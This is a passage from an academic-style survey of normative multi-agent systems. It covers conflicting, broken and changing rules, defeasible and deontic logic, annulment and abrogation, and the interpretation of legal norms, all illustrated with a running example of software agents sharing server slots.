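An agent's powers and duties can also outlast its ability to act on them. In *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026) analyse a case loosely based on a dispute over a collection of Star Wars Lego. An owner leaves goods with a broker, who has the power to sell them and a duty to do so once the owner gives the instruction. If the broker goes bankrupt, the power to sell lapses and a creditor may seize the goods.

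The researchers represent the physical events as a Petri net, a diagram in which an action can occur only if the places that feed into it contain enough tokens. Selling uses up the token for the goods, so it can happen only once. A separate list records each party's current powers and duties. By following the possible orders of events, Marino and colleagues found three kinds of mismatch:

- After a sale, the broker still has the power to sell goods that are gone.
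- After going bankrupt, the broker has lost the power to sell but still has the goods, and so is able to hand them to a buyer.
- After a seizure, the broker still has a duty to sell goods that the creditor has taken.

None of these requires anyone to misbehave first. They result from rules that do not keep up with events.

Marino and colleagues also proved that the mismatches need different repairs if a repair may only take something away. A designer can remove a leftover power or duty by changing the rules, but can remove a leftover ability only by changing what the agent can physically do. For example, an operator that suspends an agent from the server also needs to cancel the agent's access key.

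Their model does not account for the point that the priest example illustrates, because it updates everyone's powers and duties after an action whether or not the agent had the power to perform it. It can therefore show that the bankrupt broker sold the Lego without authority, but not whether the buyer now owns it.

### Electronic institutions

An electronic institution is software that gives agents a set of roles, recognised messages and rules for dealing with one another. *Modeling Agent Institutions*, by Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, compares three frameworks for building them. All three keep the institution separate from the agents. The designers do not know which agents will join or what goals they will have, and the rules apply to agents because of what they do rather than who they are.

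In one of these frameworks, OCeAN, a designer has to specify:

- a vocabulary for the things that agents talk about
- the actions and events that can occur, with their preconditions and effects
- the roles that agents can play
- a language for acts such as promising, requesting and informing
- the institutional powers that agents need for institutional actions
- the obligations, prohibitions and permissions

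*Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) defines an institution as a set of artefacts, roles, actions and norms. A separate "grounding" connects these to a real setting. When children play football in a meadow, for example, the grounding may assign two trees as goalposts and Tom as goalkeeper. With a different grounding, the same institution could govern a match between robots.

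For the server, the artefacts would be the slots, the roles would be member and monitor, and the actions would be booking, releasing and reporting. The operator could then move the institution to a new server by changing only the grounding. But Tomic and colleagues allow each agent only one role, so a member that also served as a monitor would need a role that combined the two.

An institution's software also needs information about events outside it. ANTE, a framework for electronic contracts, relies on statements by agents that have the power to report events. On the server, a monitor might report that A left its slot idle. This report would make the idle slot an institutional fact, and A would owe a fine. Even if the monitor was mistaken, A would owe the fine until an official corrected the record.

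ANTE also borrows default rules from contract law. These rules apply unless the parties agree otherwise. Two agents arranging a swap would not need to negotiate what happens if one withdraws, because a default rule could require compensation of 1 unit. If they preferred 2 units, or none, they could say so in their contract. Such rules not only restrict agents but also help them make agreements.

The frameworks differ in how much disobedience they allow. Tomic and colleagues note that agents cannot violate norms in ISLANDER, an early tool for designing electronic institutions. Fornara and colleagues think that an electronic market may need this degree of control, but that a system for resolving conflicts may not. Complete control brings the legal model close to an ordinary protocol. The model still has roles and recognised acts, but it doesn't need officials to respond to violations.

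### The legalistic and interactionist views

Boella and colleagues contrasted two views of normative multi-agent systems in 2008, and their main target was electronic institutions. On the legalistic view, norms are a top-down instrument for regulating an open system. Agents often comply because of sanctions, not because they share the norms. They may have some freedom to create their own norms, but mostly by making contracts with one another.

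On the interactionist view, norms are regularities that emerge from the bottom up, without a system of enforcement. Agents conform because their goals coincide, because they feel part of the group, or because they share its values. Blame and exclusion are often enough without formal sanctions. Boella and colleagues thought this view suited online communities better. They criticised electronic institutions for often having no hierarchy and usually not letting agents create new norms.

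One of their examples comes from the online game *EverQuest*. Its owner, Sony, included a monster called the Sleeper that was meant to be too strong for anyone to kill. Nearly 200 players from rival groups joined forces and almost killed it, but Sony intervened to save it. Sony let the players win the next day, but much of the later discussion was about the trust the company had lost.

Boella and colleagues tell the story to show that players can organise themselves in ways no designer expected. It also reveals a weakness in how Sony used its authority. Sony had relied on the monster's strength rather than a rule, so the players broke no rule by attacking it. Sony could change the outcome because it controlled the software, but the players did not see the change as legitimate. A legal system addresses this problem by limiting what the authority may do and requiring it to announce rules in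 advance.

### Five levels of norm autonomy

Boella and colleagues also put the two views on a scale of five levels, according to how much control the agents have over norms. Applied to the server, the levels are roughly as follows:

1. **Off-line design.** The designer imposes the norms and the system enforces them automatically. The booking software takes back every idle slot.
2. **Norm representation.** The system represents its norms explicitly, so agents can communicate and negotiate about them. An agent can cite the release rule in a complaint.
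3. **Norm manipulation.** Agents can add and remove norms by following the system's own procedures. They can vote to exempt slots after midnight from the release rule.
4. **Social reality.** Agents recognise, create and enforce norms as they interact, and can form organisations. Several agents start to refuse swaps with known hoarders, and the others adopt this as a norm.
5. **Moral reality.** The norms create a new morality. The agents might come to treat hoarding as wrong in itself, even where no rule forbids it.

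By 2008, existing systems had reached only the first three levels, and researchers were starting on the fourth. Boella and colleagues expected each level to take much more effort to build than the one before. They left the fifth level mostly undefined but distinguished it from machine ethics, which they saw as more concerned with how agents make decisions under norms than with creating a new ethics.

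The scale usefully distinguishes what agents can do about a norm they dislike. At the first level they can do nothing, at the second they can argue, and at the third they can repeal it. The scale is less convincing as a path from law to interaction, because the third of its five levels is the most like law. At that level agents change norms through set procedures, so it has the rules of change that Hart thought social norms lacked.

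The fourth level also needs legal devices. The tools that Boella and colleagues call for include roles for agents that monitor and sanction others, and powers for some agents to decide whether a new case falls under an existing concept or which of two conflicting norms prevails. These agents are officials, even if the community itself appoints them. The interactionist view therefore mainly changes who holds authority rather than removing the need for it.

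### From custom to law and back

A norm can also begin as a custom and become a law, as driving on the left did in Britain. According to Mellema and colleagues, this usually happens when an authority decides that a social or moral norm is important or needs active enforcement, then writes it down and announces it. The norm tends to become more abstract, specifying a desired situation instead of particular actions, so that it covers more cases. The sanctions also change, since a community mostly punishes offenders by lowering their standing, while an authority can impose fines.

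On the server, the custom of releasing slots for a swap at noon might become a rule requiring both parties to release their slots within the same minute. The rule would cover swaps at any hour, and a new agent could read it instead of learning from failed swaps. But two strangers could no longer work out which minute to choose from the rule alone. The operator would have to keep noon as the default, because the fixed time had solved the coordination problem.

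Mellema and colleagues conclude that an abolished law can persist "by habit" as a social or moral norm. They point out that when the Netherlands raised the speed limit on some motorways from 120 to 130 kilometres an hour, many drivers kept to 120, especially at first.

The example does not establish that much. Driving at 120 was still legal, and some drivers may have wanted to save fuel or not noticed the new signs. A habit is a norm only if people hold others to it. Better evidence would be that drivers disapproved of those who went at 130.

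The same test would work on the server. Suppose the operator abolishes the rule that agents must confirm each booking an hour in advance. If agents keep sending confirmations because nobody has updated their programs, only a habit remains. If they also keep complaining about agents that don't confirm, the rule has survived as a social norm.

Balke and colleagues go further and describe legal and social norms as forming a "recursive cycle". People use the political process to turn new social norms into policies and laws, which can in time change the institutions that made them. "Legalistic" and "interactionist" therefore work better as descriptions of how a norm is supported at a given time than as names for two kinds of norm. The operator's fines and the other agents' complaints could both support the release rule at once. To end the rule, the operator could withdraw the fines immediately,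 but would also have to persuade the agents, or their owners, to stop complaining.

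## Legal rules that conflict, are broken or change

An authority can issue new legal rules at any time, so the rules accumulate gradually and are not always consistent. Two rules may require opposite actions, an agent may have a new obligation because it has broken a rule, or a rule may have changed since the event in question.

### Rules with exceptions

Suppose the server's operator decides that an agent that has just run a backup must keep its next slot in case the backup fails. A programmer could rewrite the release rule to mention backups, but after a dozen such changes the program would be hard to match to the operator's text. Balke and colleagues, in the volume edited by Andrighetto and colleagues, therefore want each formal rule to correspond to one provision in the source, with exceptions kept separate from the general rule.

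This works only if the general rule is defeasible, which means that its conclusion holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. Governatori and Rotolo (2008), in *Changing Legal Systems*, use a logic with three kinds of rule:

- **Strict rules** have no exceptions. If an agent has cancelled a booking, it does not hold the slot.
- **Defeasible rules** hold normally. If a slot is unused, its holder must release it.
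- **Defeaters** only block a conclusion. If the booking log was down, the program may not conclude that a slot was unused, but this gives it no reason to conclude that the slot was in use.

To reach a defeasible conclusion, a program first finds a rule that supports it and whose conditions are met. It then checks that every rule supporting the opposite conclusion either does not apply or is weaker than an applicable rule that supports the original conclusion. If two applicable rules conflict and neither is stronger, the program draws neither conclusion.

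A separate list records which rules are stronger, and the ranking can vary with time. Governatori and Rotolo, in the second part of *Changing Legal Systems*, give the example of water restrictions in South East Queensland in January 2007. Residents could not water their gardens, except on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays at odd-numbered houses and on Wednesdays, Fridays and Sundays at even-numbered houses. A ban and two permissions are enough to represent this, if the ban is stronger than both permissions on Mondays and weaker than one of them on each of the other days.

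### When the priorities disagree

*Norm Defeasibility in an Institutional Normative Framework* (Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, 2008) lists lawyers' three traditional principles for ranking rules. The more specific rule prevails (*lex specialis*), the rule from the higher authority prevails (*lex superior*), and the more recent rule prevails (*lex posterior*).

These principles can contradict one another. Suppose the operator posts the backup rule on 1 March. On 1 May, after complaints about waiting times, the operator posts a general rule that no agent may keep a slot it is not using. On 10 May, agent A finishes a backup just before three o'clock. It holds the three o'clock slot but has no other job to run. The backup rule requires A to keep the slot, and the May rule forbids it. The backup rule is more specific, but the May rule is more recent. The operator issued both, so neither has higher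 authority.

Defeasible logic can represent this conflict but cannot resolve it. Without a priority between the two rules, a program derives neither that A must keep the slot nor that A must release it. If the programmer added a priority for each principle, each rule would override the other, and the logic does not allow such cycles.

The principles themselves therefore need a ranking, and a traditional legal maxim provides it: a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one. By this maxim, A keeps the slot. But the maxim is only a presumption about what the lawmaker intended. If the operator complained in the May announcement that slots were standing idle after backups, A should release the slot.

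Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, rank the principles the other way. Their calculus models what a listener should infer from one speaker's successive instructions. For example, a sister says "Do not help me cook" and some weeks later says "Help me cook these vegetables". Obligations extend to more general actions, so someone who must help cook vegetables must also help cook. Prohibitions extend to more specific actions, so someone who may not cook may not cook vegetables. A later instruction defeats earlier inferences that it contradicts.

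The order of the instructions therefore matters. If the sister first forbids cooking vegetables and then demands help with cooking them, the demand creates an exception, and other ways of cooking vegetables stay forbidden. If she makes the demand first, the later, more general ban cancels the demand completely. By the same reasoning, A would have to release its slot.

Olson and colleagues call the preference for specific rules a "red herring", because in many cases where a specific rule seems to win, the rules do not conflict. A person can obey both "You must cook" and "You cannot cook vegetables" by cooking something else. This is convincing for such cases, but A cannot obey both of its rules. In A's case the calculus gives the specific rule no weight, because the calculus always follows the latest instruction. That suits a speaker who changes her mind, but it suits a file of rules less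 well, because whoever adds a general rule may have meant existing exceptions to continue, or may have forgotten them. Olson and colleagues point out that the philosopher John Horty, who was more concerned with legal theory, treated norms as a set in which order does not matter.

Their argument also depends on the principle that an obligation to do something extends to more general actions. This principle comes from standard deontic logic, where it has an odd consequence. If A ought to release its slot, then A ought to release its slot or crash the server, because releasing the slot is one way to do either. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, report that most logicians blame this result, known as Ross's paradox, on the everyday use of "or".

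Olson and colleagues planned to extend the calculus to norms from different people and institutions. The agents on the server would need this because an agent may receive incompatible instructions from its owner and the operator. The researchers were also building the calculus into a system that lets users update their norms in ordinary language.

Contracts often have to override the rules of a higher authority. In Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira's framework, a general rule requires a supplier to deliver within two time steps of an order. A group of companies can agree that one of them, Jim, has five time steps for orders of 100 units or more. When both rules apply to an order, the rule from the narrower agreement defeats the general one for that order only. This lets agents write short contracts and leave the rest to default rules. But every rule in the framework can be defeated this way, so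 two agents on the server could agree to exempt each other from the release rule at the expense of the other eighteen. The operator would have to specify which rules no contract can override.

Applying priorities takes little computation. In basic defeasible logic, the time grows in proportion to the size of the set of rules and facts. Revising the priorities so that the rules produce a desired conclusion is harder. This problem is NP-complete in general, as is finding a useful social law. The 2024 calculus also has to test whether one description of the circumstances implies another. If descriptions can combine "and", "or" and "not" freely, no known method does this quickly in every case.

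Moral norms can conflict too, but a ranking of values may settle which one prevails. They can also have specific exceptions, as when an emergency excuses a broken promise. The principles that favor a higher authority's rule or a later rule require an issuer and a date, which conventions lack. If some agents start to swap slots at six instead of noon, the new practice does not prevail just because it is newer, since an agent only needs to know which time its partner will use.

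### What an agent owes after a breach

Some duties, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, arise only when an agent has broken another duty. On the server, an agent that keeps an unused slot might have to pay the others the 5 units they lose. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (Braga, Haeulser and Santos, 2017) argues that agent systems need such duties because autonomous agents may disobey.

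The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic cannot represent these duties properly. In his example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours but does not go. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them.

The same structure appears on the server. Let p stand for "A releases its slot" and q for "A pays no compensation":

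1. A ought to release its slot: O(p).
2. It ought to be that if A releases its slot, it pays no compensation: O(p → q).
3. If A does not release its slot, it ought to pay compensation: ¬p → O(¬q).
4. A does not release its slot: ¬p.

Standard deontic logic derives a contradiction from these statements, although they seem consistent. One of its axioms is that if O(p → q) holds, then O(p) implies O(q). Statements 1 and 2 therefore give O(q), so A ought to pay nothing. Statements 3 and 4 give O(¬q), so A ought to pay. Under another axiom, nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, so these two results contradict each other. Since anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, an agent that reasoned this way could derive any obligation, including one to delete everybody's files.

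Rewriting statement 2 or statement 3 removes the contradiction but makes the rewritten statement redundant. If statement 3 becomes O(¬p → ¬q), it follows from statement 1. O(¬p → r) follows from O(p) whatever r is, so it would be equally true that if A keeps its slot, it ought to crash the server. If statement 2 becomes p → O(q) instead, it follows from statement 4, because a conditional with a false first part counts as true.

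Standard deontic logic divides situations only into ideal and non-ideal ones. In every ideal situation, A releases its slot, so the logic cannot distinguish a hoarder that pays from one that does not.

### A repair that ranks situations

In the late 1960s, several logicians replaced this division with a ranking. One of them, Bengt Hansson, wrote that after a breach we have to "make the best out of the sad circumstances". For the server, the ranking is:

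| Rank | A's slot | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Released | None |
| 2 | Released | Paid |
| 3 | Kept | Paid |
| 4 (worst) | Kept | None |

Obligations now take the form O(q | p), which means "q ought to be the case, given p". This is true if q holds in the best of the situations where p holds. In the best situation overall, rank 1, A releases its slot and pays nothing. A therefore ought to release its slot, and if it does, it ought to pay nothing. The best situation where A keeps the slot is rank 3, in which A pays, so if A keeps the slot, it ought to pay.

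The statements are now all true together, and none of the three duties follows from the other statements. For example, swapping ranks 3 and 4 would make the duty to compensate false without affecting the other two duties.

A's situation is no longer ideal, and the logic cannot derive a present duty to pay from the ranking and the fact that A kept the slot. One solution is to discard every situation that the facts rule out and choose the best of the rest. If A has kept the slot for the whole hour, only ranks 3 and 4 remain, so A should pay.

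But once the program has discarded the situations in which A releases its slot, it can no longer derive that A should have done so, and it fails to detect the violation. Pigozzi and van der Torre call this the drowning problem. The operator's program could avoid it by recording the violation before discarding anything. It should also discard only situations that A can no longer bring about. At ten past three, A can still release a three o'clock slot, so its duty is to do that rather than keep the slot and pay.

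A program also has to distinguish exceptions from violations. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss a set of rules for holiday cottages, under which a cottage must not have a fence, any fence must be white, and a cottage near a cliff must have a fence. A fence is therefore an exception near a cliff but a violation in a meadow. Similarly, an agent that keeps a slot because of the backup rule owes nothing, whereas a hoarder owes 5 units. A program that stops deriving the duty to release in both cases cannot determine which agent has to pay.

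Adding times to the duties avoids the paradox in many practical cases. A's duty to release the slot ends with the hour, and its duty to pay begins afterwards, so the two never apply at once. But the paradox also arises for duties that hold at the same time. In another of Pigozzi and van der Torre's examples, there should be no dog, there should be a warning sign if there is a dog, and no sign if there is no dog. The ranking handles this case without using times.

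Braga and colleagues prefer not to treat norms as true or false. Following the jurist Hans Kelsen, they represent each norm as a possible world, in a logic that can also rank norms by precedence. When an agent breaks a norm, the norm therefore stays in the model alongside the fact that the agent broke it.

Ranking situations becomes harder as the number of relevant facts grows. Two yes-or-no facts give the four situations in the table, but twenty give more than a million, because each added fact doubles the number. In practice, a program would have to generate the ranking from a few general rules instead of storing it in full.

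Moral norms share this problem, and Chisholm's own example is a moral one, but conventions mostly do not. For example, if two agents choose different times for a swap, both lose, but neither owes the other anything. A duty to compensate can arise only if the group has come to treat the usual time as a norm.

### Three kinds of date

A legal rule can also change after an agent has acted on it. To work out the consequences, a program must track when the rule is in force, when it can produce effects, and when those effects hold.

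Suppose that on 1 June the operator posts a rule that fines an agent 5 units for keeping an unused slot. The rule is in force from that day, but it applies only to slots kept from 8 June onwards, so that owners have time to adjust their agents. It can therefore produce effects only from 8 June. If agent A keeps an unused slot on 10 June, it owes 5 units from 11 June until it pays.

Balke and colleagues argue that a language for norms has to represent both effects that outlast their cause and effects that end with it. A debt, for example, continues until the debtor pays it, even if the debtor never offends again. A ban on smoking in public buildings applies to a person only while that person is inside one.

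Governatori and Rotolo use an invented tax law to show how much can depend on dates. Under a rule in force from 1 January, people whose income exceeds $100,000 by 31 January pay a top rate of 50 per cent, which the tax office calculates as of 28 February. On 15 February, the legislature cuts the rate to 30 per cent. An employee whose income passes the threshold on 4 January pays 50 per cent if she files her tax return on 20 January, but 30 per cent if she waits until after 15 February, because a different version of the rule then applies.

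### Annulment and abrogation

An authority can end a rule by abrogation or annulment. Abrogation ends the rule only for later events, so the rule still applies to earlier ones. Annulment also cancels the rule's past effects, as if it had never been enacted. Lawyers say abrogation works *ex nunc* (from now) and annulment *ex tunc* (from then), although the terms vary between legal systems.

To compare them, suppose that a second rule on the server gives every fined agent a black mark, which lasts until 31 August and bars it from morning slots. The events are:

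| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The operator posts the fine rule |
| 8 June | The rule starts to apply |
| 10 June | A keeps an unused slot |
| 11 June | A owes 5 units and receives a black mark |
| 15 June | A pays |
| 20 June | C keeps an unused slot, but nobody notices |
| 1 July | The operator ends the fine rule |
| 3 July | B keeps an unused slot |
| 5 July | A monitor reports both B and C |

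The position on 5 July depends on how the operator ended the rule. The last column shows what happens if the operator just deletes it from a database that stores each fine and black mark as a separate record:

| | Abrogation | Annulment | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's payment of 5 units | Remains valid | Loses its legal basis | Remains on record |
| A's black mark | Lasts until 31 August | Lapses | Remains on record |
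| C, for 20 June | Owes 5 units | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |
| B, for 3 July | Owes nothing | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |

Deleting the rule has the effect of abrogation for A and of annulment for C. In a database that stored no conclusions and derived every duty from the current rules, deletion would also cancel A's black mark. Governatori and Rotolo accept that removing a rule from such a system can represent annulment. But the system could then no longer show why the operator was entitled to collect 5 units from A on 15 June. Balke and colleagues rule out deletion whenever a system has to reason about norms that were valid in the past.

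Abrogation and annulment can overlap. In an example from Governatori and Rotolo, a 2006 rule classifies people with incomes below 5,000 euros as needy, and another rule gives needy people free council housing. In 2007, the legislature lowers the limit to 3,000 euros and gives needy people medical aid. If it also abrogates the old limit retroactively, lawyers may argue that someone with an income of 4,000 euros loses the classification as needy, and so does not qualify for the medical aid, but keeps the housing they received because of it.

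### Keeping every version of the rules

Governatori and Rotolo first tried to represent these changes without dates, using general methods for revising a set of beliefs. A method that revised only the conclusions gave absurd results. Suppose a rule says that people with high incomes pay the top tax rate, and it is a fact that someone has a high income. Withdrawing that fact left a rule that everyone pays the top rate. Other methods kept the rules intact but could not handle retroactive changes.

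They therefore proposed two timelines. One records the successive versions of the legal system. The other runs inside each version and contains the past and future according to that version. In the version of 15 June, A owes the fine for 10 June. If the operator annuls the rule on 1 July, then in the version of 5 July, A never owed it. The two statements are consistent because they belong to different versions. A retroactive change alters the past only in later versions.

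In the second part of their work, Governatori and Rotolo turned this idea into a logic. To abrogate a rule, the program marks it as void from a certain date, and conclusions it has already produced carry over into later versions. Annulment takes more work because the program also has to trace and cancel the conclusions that depended on the rule, while keeping any that have another basis. If A was also barred from morning slots for crashing the server on 12 June, annulling the fine cancels the debt and the black mark but leaves A barred.

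The negative result about simpler methods later proved too strong. In *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic*, Rotolo (2010) found that methods that revise the rules themselves can, under some restrictions, capture significant aspects of annulment and abrogation.

Amendments to rules can also conflict. One might double a fine from 1 August while another abolishes it from the same day. In *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues express the amendments in defeasible logic too, so that a program can handle conflicts between them like any other conflict between rules.

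Rules that change are also harder to design. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) describes a producer that can serve one customer at a time and two customers that keep asking for the same goods. If a fixed rule favours one customer, the other is never served, and without any rule, one of them may still wait forever. A rule that gives them priority in turn serves both, but the system has to record whose turn it is.

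Finding a fixed set of rules that achieves a given goal is NP-complete, whereas Huang and colleagues proved that finding a changing set is EXPTIME-complete. It is certain that no method solves every case of an EXPTIME-complete problem quickly, because the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. This result applies to rules that agents cannot break and changes that the designer plans in advance. It does not measure the computation needed to annul a fine, which depends mainly on how many later decisions relied on the fine.

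Like legal rules, moral and conventional norms can have effects that persist, as when someone who broke a promise still owes an apology a year later. But an authority annuls or abrogates a legal rule on a particular date, whereas nobody has the authority to declare that a convention never existed. A community that comes to see an old moral rule as unjust may apologise to the people it punished, which resembles annulment, but it usually has no procedure for deciding which effects of the punishment to undo.

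## Interpreting legal rules, proving violations and deciding disputes

A program that ranks the server's rules and tracks their dates may still be unable to tell whether an agent has broken one, because its logic takes facts such as "the slot was unused" as given. Somebody has to decide what "unused" means, find out what the agent did, and settle any dispute between the parties.

### Open texture

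Hart's classic example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether bicycles, roller skates or toy cars are. A word has a core of settled cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, a feature of language Hart called open texture. Careful drafting makes the fringe smaller but cannot remove it, because new things keep appearing that drafters could not have listed, such as delivery robots for a park rule written in 1961.

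Sileno (2023), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, adds that legislators sometimes leave a text ambiguous on purpose because a clear commitment would be politically awkward. Casanovas (2025), in *On Ambiguity and the Expressive Function of Law*, treats ambiguity as part of how regulation works, and borrows Sunstein's observation that people who disagree about basic values can often agree on particular cases. The twenty owners on the server might never agree on what fairness is but still agree that a particular agent should have released a particular slot.

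Suppose agent A holds the two o'clock slot. At two it starts a process that only waits for its owner's data. By three the data have not arrived, and agent B has been waiting for a slot the whole time. Did A keep an unused slot?

### A definition, a purpose or an official

The operator could adopt a fixed definition, under which a slot is unused if its holder has not started a job by ten past the hour. A is then innocent, because it started a process at two. But any agent could then keep a spare slot by starting an empty process.

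The operator might therefore redefine an unused slot as one in which the processor runs below 5 per cent of capacity for ten minutes. Agent A now breaks the rule, but so does agent C, whose job pauses for twelve minutes to download a large file. A hoarder can also evade the rule by multiplying random numbers to keep the processor above the threshold. Such a definition still has advantages, because agents can check in advance whether they comply, and any two programs that apply it to the same log will reach the same answer.

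Another approach is to ask what the rule is for. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued for this against Hart in 1958, using the example of local patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful whether the rule forbids it, and Fuller thought nobody could decide without considering the rule's purpose.

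If the release rule exists to shorten waits, A's slot was unused, because B could have run a job in it. C's slot was in use, because C would have had to restart its download. An idle process does no harm when nobody is waiting, so it need not count.

This reasoning depends on a view of the rule's function. If the operator had introduced the rule to save electricity by letting the server sleep during released hours, an idle process at three in the morning would clearly be a violation. The result also depends on which sense of "function" the interpreter uses. In an earlier example, the release rule survived because three fast agents collected most of the released slots and reported every hoarder. An interpreter who took the benefit to those agents as the rule's function would call a slot unused whenever they could profit from it. Lawyers who interpret a statute by its purpose usually take that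 purpose to be what the lawmaker was trying to achieve, which avoids this result.

But the lawmaker's purpose can be hard to establish. Sileno doubts that policymakers could ever state their aims completely, partly because some aims are too contentious to publish. A purpose can also extend to cases that the rule's wording doesn't fit. Any slow program makes others wait, but it would be odd to call a slot unused while it is running one. The wording therefore has to limit what an interpreter can do in the name of the rule's purpose.

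The operator could instead appoint an official to decide doubtful cases. Boella and colleagues give the example of whether a digital signature is the same as a handwritten one. They noted in 2008 that logical models of normative systems still did not include anyone to decide such questions.

An official could ask A when it learned that the data would be late, rule on the case, and publish the ruling so that other agents know how the rule applies. This takes time, and different officials may rule differently. Appointing an official settles who makes the final decision but not which decision is right, so the official still needs grounds from the rule's text, its purpose or earlier rulings. For the server, it would be sensible to apply a fixed definition automatically in ordinary cases and let agents take other cases to an official, who would interpret the definition in light of a published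 purpose.

### Translating legal texts into code

Balke and colleagues ask for a one-to-one match between formal rules and legal provisions, which researchers in artificial intelligence and law call "isomorphism". It makes a program easier to maintain, because when a provision changes, the programmer knows which rule to change. It also lets a lawyer check each rule against its source.

Code cannot match the text perfectly, because a translator has to interpret the text. Suppose the operator's text says that agents must release unneeded slots "in good time", and a programmer encodes this as "at least 30 minutes before the hour". An agent whose owner cancels a job at 1.35 releases its two o'clock slot at once, 25 minutes ahead. The agent has a good argument that it complied with the text, but it has violated the rule as coded, and nothing in the code shows that "30 minutes" was the programmer's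 choice. Sileno therefore considers it more reasonable to aim only for code that matches a particular expert's interpretation of the text.

Logical soundness does not help with this problem, because a program can reason validly from badly translated rules. In *Compliance, Regtech, and smart legal ecosystems*, Casanovas, Hashmi and colleagues quote a 2016 complaint that most methods for checking compliance neglect whether they represent the norms faithfully.

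One attempt to keep the interpretation visible comes from the Netherlands. Van Doesburg and van Engers (2020), in *Guidelines for NMAS Applied to Calculemus-FLINT*, describe a procedure, Calculemus, with five steps:

1. State the legal question.
2. Collect the sources of norms that bear on it.
3. Write down an interpretation of them in a form that everyone with an interest can discuss.
4. Apply the interpretation to answer the question.
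5. Compare the answer with other people's, and examine any disagreements in a structured way.

For the third step they designed FLINT, a partly formal language. It has frames, or templates, for acts, for duties and for facts. An act frame for fining a hoarder on the server might contain the following:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Actor | The monitor |
| Action | Fines |
| Object | 5 units |
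| Recipient | The holder of the slot |
| Precondition | The holder kept an unused slot |
| Postcondition | The holder has a duty to pay 5 units |

If the precondition is false, the act is invalid and no duty arises. A duty ends when its holder performs the act it requires. If the holder neglects the duty, other acts may become available, such as suspending the holder. Van Doesburg and van Engers report using the method to work out the tasks of the Dutch immigration service from the Aliens Act and to compare how Britain and the Netherlands apply the clauses that exclude some people from refugee status.

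Van Doesburg and van Engers define a norm as one agent's interpretation of a source. A and B could therefore each write their own frames, and a comparison would show that they disagree only about what "unused" means in the precondition. This helps locate the dispute, but the definition oddly implies that A and B are subject to different norms, when they seem to disagree about the same norm. The operator needs a single answer about whether A owes 5 units. Van Doesburg and van Engers recognise that the system needs further norms for resolving such disputes, but in 2020 their method supported only simple forms of resolution.

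### Why norms in computers are not just software

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt objects to what she calls code-driven law, meaning legal norms that an authority has written as computer code. In ordinary law, a legislature enacts a rule, and others later interpret it and apply it to cases. Code combines these steps into one, so an affected person cannot argue for a different reading of the rule before it is applied.

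Sileno replies that engineers can keep the stages apart if they stop treating norms as ordinary software. He proposes normware, a third level of description besides hardware and software. Unlike software, which controls a machine that carries out whatever instruction it receives, normware guides a system that evaluates each directive alongside others that may override it.

The same instruction can serve as control or as guidance. Suppose a program's rule is "cancel any slot that stays idle for ten minutes". As control, the rule cancels C's slot during its long download. As guidance, it proposes a cancellation, which another component can suspend while C appeals. Sileno wants such systems to let an agent appeal against a single decision, such as the cancellation of C's slot, and to let a higher authority overrule the method behind the decisions, such as the ten-minute test. People would oversee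 the software as higher courts oversee lower ones.

This is a convincing answer to Hildebrandt if somebody hears the appeals, but Sileno's concept of normware is very broad. He counts trained classifiers and electronically controlled doors as normware because they regulate something, and he holds that every computer program has a normative interpretation. But a locked door, like the ticket barrier, can only implement a norm. The proposal's distinction between rules that agents can and cannot contest is more useful.

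### Proving a violation

Boella and colleagues point out that virtual environments keep log files, which can serve as evidence of what agents did. The server's log records that A's process hardly used the processor, but nobody can tell from the log, or by looking inside A, whether A still expected data at two o'clock.

Statistical evidence has a different weakness. Suppose a program that looks for dummy jobs flags 90 per cent of them, but also flags 5 per cent of genuine jobs. If 100 out of 2,000 jobs are dummies, the program flags 90 dummies and 95 genuine jobs. A flagged job is therefore slightly more likely to be genuine than a dummy, and an operator who fined the agent behind every flagged job would punish more innocent agents than guilty ones.

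The monitor could gather a second piece of evidence by asking the holder of each flagged job for some output. If 80 per cent of dummies and 10 per cent of genuine jobs fail this test, 72 dummies and about 10 genuine jobs fail both checks, so roughly 88 per cent of the agents that the operator fines are guilty. But 28 of the 100 dummies now escape. The operator has to decide how much certainty to demand and who must supply the evidence. Courts usually require it from the accuser, but it may be reasonable to make the holder of a flagged job explain it, because only the holder has the information.

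Legal systems also exclude some evidence that is true and relevant. Suppose B breaks into A's memory and finds the instruction "run a dummy job until three". Many courts would exclude evidence that an investigator obtained in a comparable way. The official on the server might do the same, and A would then go unpunished although everyone knew what it had done. The reason for excluding the evidence is to discourage agents from breaking into one another, which has nothing to do with waiting times.

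A program that derives a fine from any true statement in its database cannot apply such a rule. To do so, it would have to distinguish "A ran a dummy job" from "the official may treat it as established that A ran a dummy job", and record where each piece of evidence came from. The operator must also decide how far the exclusion extends. If B uses what it found to tell the monitor exactly when to inspect A's job, the inspection itself is lawful, but it would not have happened without the break-in.

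### Agents that do not know the rule

An agent may also break a rule it has never received. Boella and colleagues say that people often violate norms through distraction, ignorance or lack of resources, and gain nothing by it. They expect the same in virtual worlds, where the norms may be unfamiliar.

Courts rarely accept ignorance of the law as an excuse, but legislatures normally have to publish their laws. The server's operator can also require every agent to acknowledge the current rules before it makes a booking. This shows that the agent received the rules, but a language-model agent may not retain them from one session to the next.

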